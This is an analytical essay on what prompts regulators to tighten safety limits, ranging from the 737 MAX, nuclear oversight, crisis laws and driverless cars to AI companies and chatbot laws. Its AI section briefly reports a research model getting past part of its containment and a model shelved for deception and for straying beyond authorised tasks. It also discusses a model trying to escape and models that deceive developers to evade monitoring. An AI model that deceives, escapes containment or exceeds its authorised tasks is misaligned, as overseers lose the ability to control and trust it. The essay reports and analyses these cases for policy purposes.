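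Most of the predicted crashes lay far in the future, when the fleet would be much larger, so the forecast is a weaker case for grounding the aircraft than it sounds. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate some 230 aircraft-years. This implies about a 2.4 per cent chance of another crash before the fix, with about five expected deaths.

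American transport officials valued a life at roughly $10 million at the time, so avoiding those deaths was worth about $50 million. If a new airliner of this type rents for $300,000 a month, leaving 400 of them idle for seven months would cost $840 million, so by its own numbers the FAA had a reasonable case for waiting.

The weak point was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when the software misfired. At that rate, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 misfires, or one in every 96 aircraft-years. But the software had already misfired on two Lion Air flights, and one of them had crashed. The other flight was on the same aircraft the day before, and its crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. If only one pilot in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two misfires is about 2 per cent.

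Nobody had tested the assumption on ordinary airline pilots, so suppose that it deserves the weight of a single trial. Adding one failure in two real misfires gives a new estimate of

(0.01 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.34.

At that failure rate, another crash before July was more likely than not, and grounding was worth its cost. Given the figures above, grounding would have been worth its cost at any failure rate over about 18 per cent. The directive probably lowered the rate somewhat, but the FAA had little evidence that the rate had fallen to 1 per cent.

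Boeing had more evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took over ten seconds to respond to a misfire. FAA guidance allows four seconds. The pilot described the result as catastrophic, and the committee's staff found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, defended the decision by saying pilots are part of the system and the agency relies on them to do certain things. He also said he did not know the details of the forecast, and the FAA would not tell the committee which officials knew them. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but later wrote that it knew about the software's role.

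The transport department's inspector general was less critical, finding that the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. But AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the guidance for this process was a decade old and that the FAA lacked measurable data on human behaviour. In a separate review, the National Academies complained that the public could see too little of the method, according to Flying. These criticisms fit the arithmetic, because the FAA's procedure allowed an untested guess about pilots to determine the answer.

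The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March (Fortune, 2020), three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had acted. The inspector general found that officials had waited for more detailed flight data and had not overruled any internal recommendation to ground the aircraft sooner. The agency had had a numerical warning for three months but did not stop the flights until after the second crash.

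In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. It also announced an audit of the production line and closer monitoring of incidents in service. The FAA may have learned to act on precursors to fatal accidents, but publicity could also explain why it acted so quickly, since passengers had filmed the hole.

### A rule that could move deaths to the road

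The 737 MAX crashes also led Weisman and Van Doren (2020) to warn of the opposite error. They argued that costly new aviation rules could endanger travellers, since higher fares lead some people to drive. The best-studied example of this effect is a much older proposal about infants.

American airlines let children under two travel on an adult's lap. After an infant held this way died in a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa, the safety board recommended that every child have a restraint seat, which would require parents to buy an extra ticket. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that such a rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. Even if every family kept flying, at an extra $200 per round trip the rule would cost $1.28 billion for each life saved.

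Some families would drive instead of flying. Newman and his co-authors calculated that the extra deaths on the road would outnumber the lives saved in the air if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of families switched. The exact threshold depends on how far and how safely they would drive. Newman, a paediatrician, said in UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) that the money could save many more lives if spent on other safety measures.

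The FAA has refused to make child seats compulsory on planes. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated that a rule would cause 72 more transport deaths over ten years, or about seven a year, whereas Newman and his co-authors expected only a small net increase. Both estimates depend on how many families would drive instead of flying, which nobody has observed under such a rule. The case against the rule is still strong, because the rule would save so few lives even if none did.

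The separation of roles worked well here because the investigators could say truthfully that a seat might have saved the child, while the regulator could ask what would happen to everyone else. A cheaper option than a mandate is for airlines to let parents reserve the seat next to them free on flights that are not full, a suggestion Miller mentions in *Tips from Other Journals*. This would give no family a reason to drive.

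### Colour-coded thresholds at nuclear plants

America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, also tries to decide how it will respond before anything goes wrong. In 2000 it introduced an oversight system that grades each plant's performance with four colours. Inspectors grade a fault mainly by how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The table gives the thresholds and, in simplified form, the response to a single result of each colour.

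| Colour | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 1 in a million | normal inspections, and the owner corrects the fault |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | an extra inspection of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a broader inspection, including related weaknesses |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | a large team inspects the whole plant, and the NRC may issue orders |

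Several white results in the same area can trigger the same response as a yellow result. If performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC does not let the plant operate.

Plant owners also report running counts of events, which get their own colour ratings. The count of unplanned emergency shutdowns, for example, is rated white above three in 7,000 hours of operation, yellow above six and red above 25. A plant that averages one shutdown per 7,000 hours will have four or more in about 2% of such periods by chance alone. With around 100 reactors, that would mean about two false alarms a year. This is tolerable because a white rating leads only to an extra inspection.

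The same scale therefore covers single faults and accumulated counts, and either can lead to a response without press coverage. The owner also knows in advance how the regulator will respond to a given result, which makes it harder for either side to bargain after a bad year.

Like the precursor programme, though, the system can grade only what somebody has measured or found. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, with green indicators, until workers discovered the hole in its reactor lid in 2002. The thresholds also apply to individual plants, so they don't determine what to do when an accident abroad suggests that the requirements for every plant are too weak.

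### A cost test, and three orders that avoided it

New requirements for existing American reactors have to satisfy the backfit rule. The NRC must show that a change would substantially increase protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost. Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run, a core accident would cost $200 billion, and a modification would lower the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The benefit is

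20 × 0.00001 × $200 billion = $40 million,

so a modification costing $10 million is worthwhile. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, the benefit would be $4 million and it would fail the test.

A regulator can still learn from a disaster under this rule, but somebody has to make the argument with numbers. If an accident showed that the original risk was ten times higher than engineers had believed, a modification that removes a fixed share of that risk would prevent ten times as much harm as they had estimated, and could now pass the test.

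The rule exempts measures needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety the law demands. A federal court held in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh costs when it sets that minimum. The NRC can therefore consider a measure's cost only if it decides that the measure goes beyond adequate protection.

In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC issued three orders, and none had to pass the cost test. One required portable equipment to keep reactors cool during a long loss of power, and another required stronger vents on certain older designs. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders* explains that the commissioners described both orders as necessary for adequate protection, which exempted the orders from the test.

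The third order required gauges that let plant staff check the water level in spent fuel pools from a distance. At Fukushima, people feared that one pool had boiled dry, and crews used helicopters and water cannon to refill the pools while three reactors were in trouble. Later analysis found that the water in that pool had never fallen below the top of the fuel. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) described the gauges as a significant improvement but did not claim that they were needed for adequate protection. Instead, the commission exempted the order from the backfit rule.

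Its reasons were that it did not yet have enough information for a full analysis, that the accident was unprecedented in its cause and sequence, that Congress wanted quick action, and that many of the people consulted supported the order. It called the exemption "a highly exceptional action".

There was a good case for the gauges, which addressed a real cause of confusion during the accident and were a small change for a nuclear plant. The reasons for skipping the cost test are less convincing as a precedent. A lack of information, pressure from Congress and broad support follow almost any disaster, when a cost test is most useful. The NRC also said that an accident like Fukushima was unlikely in the United States and that reactors could safely keep running. That is hard to reconcile with calling the first two orders necessary for the legal minimum of safety, unless the minimum had risen.

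The commission was stricter about what to require when it turned the orders into a permanent rule in 2019. The Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* puts the cost at about $110,000 per site, down from $1.7 million in the draft. The majority had dropped a general requirement that plants prepare for the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had found possible, leaving these to be decided plant by plant. Two commissioners objected. Whether the change was sensible restraint or a failure to learn from the accident depends on those decisions, but it seems sound to have issued quick orders for the obvious gaps and debated the rest more slowly.

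### Should laws passed in a crisis expire?

A legislature can override all of these arrangements by passing a new law. The fullest debate about how to limit the resulting damage concerns finance. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the legal scholar Romano argues that financial crashes, like the attacks of September 2001, push legislators into passing ready-made proposals before anyone understands the cause. One example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and required independent audit committees although research had found little benefit from them. Another is the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which called for 400 new regulations but did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the financial crisis.

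Mistakes in such laws last because repeal is difficult. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's auditing requirements. Romano therefore proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. By then, people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes her proposal for a dedicated review process to help Congress decide whether to renew a law.

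Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that reform can pass only in a crisis. Investors are numerous and scattered, while banks are few, rich and well organised. A crash makes it worthwhile for a politician to mobilise the investors, but afterwards the banks regain their influence and weaken the law through slow implementation, lax enforcement and amendments. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". He argues that the industry will soon remove any real flaws in the law, and that an expiry date on the law would let it remove the good parts as well.

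Coffee's claim that reform passes only in crises is too strong for banking. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 major American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Only ten passed during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. But those periods covered far fewer years than the quiet ones, so the yearly rate was about twice as high in them, at 0.48 laws compared with 0.24. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, measured laws' importance by citations and found that the pattern of reform passing in crises fits securities laws well but banking laws much less.

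Crisis laws were also more restrictive in Romano's data. They contained an average of 1,220 words such as "shall" and "prohibited", compared with 339 in the other laws, and nearly three times as many conditional terms such as "unless". There were only ten crisis laws, so the enormous Dodd-Frank Act strongly affects these averages. More importantly, a long and restrictive law may be the right response to a crisis. Romano accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy, so the word counts aren't proof that crisis laws are worse.

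Her own account of international banking rules suggests that haste matters less. Central bankers spent about six years negotiating the Basel II accord, with expert staff and little press attention, and she thinks they still got it badly wrong. If so, the main problem is that nobody can predict how banks will respond to a rule, which is a reason to revisit all financial rules, whether or not they were written in response to a crisis.

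Romano found that the number of restrictive words in banking regulations rose over the century with only brief dips, which does not resemble Coffee's sine curve. But Coffee's cycle may still be real, because a law can become much weaker without losing any of those words. In 2018, for example, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion, collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review listed weaker rules and supervision among the causes.

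There is less evidence about expiry itself. Romano cites reviews that American states introduced in the 1970s, under which agencies closed unless legislators renewed them. Studies, mostly qualitative, judged these reviews broadly successful. But no major agency closed, and many states later dropped the reviews because of the time and cost.

Two federal laws fit Coffee's prediction better. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a temporary government backstop for terrorism insurance, which insurers and property companies wanted, and it has repeatedly renewed the scheme. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse although polls showed majority support for it. It was unclear whether the ban had reduced deaths, so letting it lapse may not have been a mistake. But in both cases the better-organised side got what it wanted. Well-organised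 groups may also defend a bad rule. Romano quotes a former head of Goldman Sachs as saying that heavy regulation acts as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

Requiring regulators to review a limit while it stays in force partly addresses each side's concern. US law requires a review of air-quality standards every five years, and the existing standards apply until they are changed, so opponents can't remove a limit merely by blocking a vote. But a bad limit also stays in force whenever the agency misses its deadline.

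## What makes developers and lawmakers tighten AI safety limits today?

AI companies and the regulators of driverless cars now sometimes tighten limits because of test results or near misses, before anybody is hurt. Legislators have moved fastest on chatbots, after suicides that made the news. Accumulated counts of harm rarely play a part, because outside driverless cars hardly anyone records both the harms and how much the systems are used. Most people learn about harm from AI through news reports, which are a poor guide to how often it happens.

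### Do news reports track harm?

Driverless cars are a rare case in which news coverage can be checked against mandatory reports. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on media coverage. They give the period as 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.

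The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch, because when the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the strongest correlation was 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

They also used the same rules to sort each month in each series into one of six phases borrowed from public health, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3 per cent), when chance would give about eight (9.7 per cent). That is a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while companies reported at least one collision in every month.

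These results don't show that journalists choose the wrong incidents. If collisions averaged ten a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered 6 per cent of them at random, the correlation between monthly collisions and monthly news reports would be only about 0.37, because there would be so few reports. Coverage might also follow serious injuries more closely than collisions, since many collisions do little harm, but the study did not test this. Still, the news reports covered between zero and four incidents a month, and none in most months, which is too few to serve as an alarm.

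News counts also don't account for how far the cars drove. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of reported incidents stayed about level while the cars drove more. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the rate per mile was falling, but the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.27). They argue that experts who know the industry can make up for poor data, and they demonstrate this by identifying turning points such as Cruise's launch in California and its exit. However, they assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which rules out the deterioration a safety alarm is supposed to detect.

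Their second case is deepfakes, which use AI to fake somebody's face or voice. Abraham and colleagues had no direct measure of exposure, so they estimated it from the popularity of eight free software projects. They also used Google searches to adjust for public interest. The adjusted risk stayed below its long-run average until March 2022, then rose to 0.43 standard deviations above it and remained there for 43 months. No month reached two standard deviations, the level they had set for an "active outbreak".

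An alarm that responds only to sudden spikes would therefore have missed a lasting increase. By rough arithmetic, a cusum designed for a rise of this size would have detected it in about a year.

The plateau is less certain than the lesson about alarms. The incident data still come from news reports, and software's popularity is a crude measure of how much people use it. Abraham and colleagues link the change in March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. They describe their results as plausible patterns rather than precise measurements.

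### One dragged pedestrian and a missing piece of video

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to run a commercial service.

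California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) rests on two separate grounds, not just the horror of one accident. It found that the cars were unsafe, because they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was hurt, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The day after the accident, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had then moved again, dragging the pedestrian. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

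Cruise's staff said they had tried to play the whole video but a bad internet connection had interrupted it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that this was probably true. It also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging that morning, and that those who met the regulators had planned to play the video without explaining it.

Cruise later estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles without a driver by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so the accident does not contradict it. But a single accident in 5 million miles is consistent with any rate from one per 0.9 million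 miles to one per 200 million. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on three weeks of simulations and searches through driving data, which Cruise carried out itself when it had a strong interest in a low figure.

Driverless test cars covered 3,267,792 miles in California in the year to November 2023, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Cruise accounted for 63 per cent of those miles, according to Reuters' *Driverless cars covered 5x more test miles in California in 2023* (2024), or about 2.1 million. At that yearly mileage, the estimate implies one such accident roughly every five to 50 years. Including Cruise's commercial trips would shorten that interval. At 100 million miles a year, a fleet would have one to ten such accidents annually.

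Waymo, Cruise's main rival, uses a benchmark of about 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco. On Cruise's figures, the flaw added between 0.01 and 0.1 such crashes per million miles, or 3 to 26 per cent of the human rate. That alone would not have made Cruise's cars more dangerous than human drivers, but it justified keeping them off the road until Cruise had installed a repair. The repair was ready within weeks, and waiting for it would have had little downside.

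The withheld information is a better reason for a longer suspension. Regulators rely on companies to report crashes, mileage and the results of investigations, and if a company leaves out the worst part of an accident, its reassuring statistics are less credible too. The department suspended only Cruise, told it to correct the deficiencies, and let Waymo continue operating. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

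### Waymo's good record and its recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For serious and fatal crashes, that means about three instead of 58. Three is a small number, but even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval for that count would mean a reduction of about 85 per cent.

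The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat them. A more important limitation is that the human benchmarks exclude freeways. Analysts also point out, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. It is also too early to conclude much about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate 271 million miles would produce only about three or four.

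Despite this record, Waymo has issued several recalls, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

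Waymo's response to problems in freeway construction zones is the clearest example of how the company decides to tighten limits. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. A safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo made changes. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo decided on a recall in June, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

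Incidents in closed lanes continued after the repair, with eight more between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 10 November a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California banned the company's driverless cars from all its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country and issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents in closed lanes.

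Waymo and the DMV were therefore acting on precursors. The ban is consistent with the 95 per cent figure, because that figure covers different roads and the danger here is to construction workers on foot. The software update did not fix the problem. The company's filing lists at least 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, after the update. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal if the cars drove far more freeway miles in the autumn, but nobody outside the company can tell without the mileage.

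Publicity may have influenced the timing. The department pointed to repeated incursions, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that it also cited the encounter with the police, which another driver had filmed and many people had watched online. The eight earlier incidents had not led to a ban. A ban could also make passengers less safe if they switch to human drivers who are more dangerous on freeways, but no published comparison settles whether they are.

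The school bus recall has run into the same difficulty. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software. A recall shows that a company has noticed a fault, but only later incident counts can show whether the repair worked.

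### Three decisions by AI developers in 2026

Developers of general-purpose AI have no measure equivalent to miles driven for cars, and most of their safety limits are voluntary. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three costly decisions, each for a different reason.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model got past part of its containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has since tightened the containment and added safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. The company was responding to a single event, apparently a precursor, since it reported no serious harm. The event showed that a barrier the company relied on could fail, and such evidence can justify an immediate pause.

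That same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests revealed these failures before the public could use the model, so it did not take an accident to stop the release. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

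In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company has not disclosed any failed test that led to it. Anthropic acted because of what future models might be able to do, for which there can be no count of past harm.

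The delay may matter less than it seems. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off.

These decisions show that AI companies can act without a public disaster. Outsiders can't tell from them how often companies see similar warnings and carry on, because they mostly hear about cases where a company stopped or somebody leaked the story. In each of these decisions, the company itself judged how much evidence was enough.

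### Chatbot laws after reported suicides

Legislators have followed the more familiar pattern with chatbots, responding to dramatic cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and later campaigned for a law in California. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT.

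In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. A similar New York law took effect the next month. OpenAI also introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

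Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

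These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by chatbots. Suicide kills about nine people in 100,000 worldwide each year. Among 800 million people with that average risk, about 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand, so neither the reported deaths nor the figure of 1.2 million shows whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or study what happens when a company changes how its chatbot responds.

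The individual cases could still justify a new rule, because the transcripts showed how a chatbot responded to somebody in danger. Raine's parents alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about suicide methods. If that is right, the fault was in the product's design and could affect many other users, just as one flooded basement can reveal a weakness at every plant with the same layout. OpenAI's own tests also showed room for improvement, as an updated model gave the response the company wanted 91 per cent of the time in difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version.

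SB 243 seems proportionate on this evidence. Referring users to a crisis service is a small burden, and the law addresses the behaviour that the families complained about. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day because he thought it could end up banning children from using chatbots. From July 2027 companies must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but they do not have to report how many users they have. If referrals double, officials will not be able to tell from the report whether more users are in distress, the service has grown, or the company has become better at recognising distress.

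### What companies must report

California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Some incidents must be reported even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

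In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must update the report later.

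Both systems should give officials better information than newspapers do. They are less useful for calculating incident rates, because developers do not have to report a measure of exposure with each incident, such as the number of tasks their models completed.

Single incidents are still useful for finding new mechanisms, and California's definition covers some important precursors. But developers can report a model's deception only if they notice it, so a year with no reports could mean that models behaved well or that they hid their misbehaviour.

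### Developers' own limits have often become looser

Companies also set their own limits in safety frameworks. These documents state which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less binding or separate document.

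The figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, changes that weakened a commitment make up about 48 per cent of the total. That comparison favours the developers, because a company might drop a firm promise and add several vague ones. A simple count also gives a minor change of wording the same weight as the removal of an important test. The figures therefore show that developers often loosened existing promises, but not that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

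The coding depends heavily on one person's judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and AI models did the first pass and the later checks. No other person coded the changes independently. In the sample that models checked, their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker, but matched much less closely on whether the company had disclosed the change.

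Google DeepMind's change to one of its thresholds is particularly relevant to trigger rules. The threshold covered AI that speeds up AI research, and an earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether the rate of progress has doubled, but they can argue indefinitely about what counts as substantial.

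Loosening a limit can be the right decision, because companies wrote the first frameworks with little experience and may have chosen some tests and thresholds that were impractical or unrelated to real danger. But readers can judge a change only if they know about it. Zhu found that companies, in their own accounts of what they had changed, did not clearly identify 64 per cent of material changes and did not mention 30 per cent at all. They failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

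The law now requires developers to give some explanation when they change their safety frameworks. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the European code, developers should reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, describe how and why each update changed them, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a company could meet these duties with a general statement, and that it should have to list every material change. A marked-up copy of the old text would do this with little effort. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but did not for its largest.

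Zhu did not study why the companies made the changes, so the results don't show that safety limits weaken when there are no disasters. But they are consistent with Coffee's account of financial regulation, in which an industry gradually weakens the rules after public attention moves on. Competition could have the same effect. A company that made a promise when it was ahead of its rivals might find it much harder to keep once they have caught up.

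### Would a warning shot bring good rules?

Some people in AI safety hope for a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but limited enough for the world to recover. Some history supports this hope. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a long deadlock over oil pollution, and Coffee argues that financial reform can pass only in a crisis. AI also meets several of the conditions that Balleisen found favourable to real reform. Reformers already have proposals that opponents have blocked, a few identifiable companies would be responsible for an incident, and other companies run similar models that might fail in the same way.

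Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early argument against relying on such an event in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cited a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room while people filled in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of people who were alone, but by only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, and that no event in AI will do the same because experts will always disagree about what it means.

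A single incident might not convince even the company concerned. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined a developer that catches its own model trying to escape. He doubted that the developer would stop using the model, because some staff would dismiss a single example as a fluke or an imitation of science fiction, and because stopping would be very expensive while competitors continued. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the company did stop after one incident. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that customers were paying for.

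Governments can also fail to act on an obvious disaster. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States took no part. A law passed after an incident may also address the wrong hazard. For example, after criminals use AI in a cyberattack, legislators might restrict access to powerful models but do nothing about models that evade their developers' control.

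Recent experience suggests that governments can pass modest rules without a warning shot. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added most of its rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which drew wide attention but was not a disaster. California also passed SB 53 without a catastrophe, but that law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. People who think transparency is enough for now can therefore see a warning shot as unnecessary, while those who want governments to be able to stop dangerous training have more reason to think only a crisis would bring such a law.

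A first serious AI incident would probably speed up rules already drafted, but waiting for one is a bad idea because nobody can choose how much harm it will do. The response would also depend on officials' existing powers. After the Cruise accident, the DMV could suspend that company's permit and state what it had to fix, without a new law or a ban on all driverless cars. The AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 lets California seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but gives it no power to suspend a model.

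## What trigger rule would suit an agreed AI safety specification?

A good trigger rule would start a review as soon as someone verifies an event that the world model rules out, even if the event hurt nobody. For harms that the parties agreed to tolerate at some rate, it would start a review only when a running count shows that the rate has probably risen. Neither trigger should tighten the specification automatically, because many incidents need a different fix.

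### Deciding what failed

A hypothetical AI agent maintains companies' computer systems. Its specification forbids it from sending customer records to outsiders and allows it to irreversibly destroy a customer's data in at most one task per million. The world model describes which machines the agent can reach and what its commands do to them. When something goes wrong, investigators need to work out which part of this arrangement failed.

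| What failed | Example | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system broke the specification | The agent emails customer records to an outsider | The agent, or the checks on it |
| The specification allowed the harm | The agent locks every employee out for a day, which nobody had thought to forbid | The specification |
| The world model was wrong | The agent writes to a backup server that the model describes as out of its reach | The world model, and every proof that relies on it |
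| Nothing, because the harm fell within the agreed risk | The agent destroys one customer's files, and the rate is still below one in a million | Nothing, but the harm goes into the count |

Only a harm that the specification allowed shows that the specification has a gap. If the specification already forbids emailing customer records and the agent emails them anyway, another rule against it adds nothing. After a harm within the agreed risk, the parties may still decide that one harmful task in a million is too many. They are entitled to tighten the limit for that reason, although they have learned something about their own values and almost nothing new about the agent.

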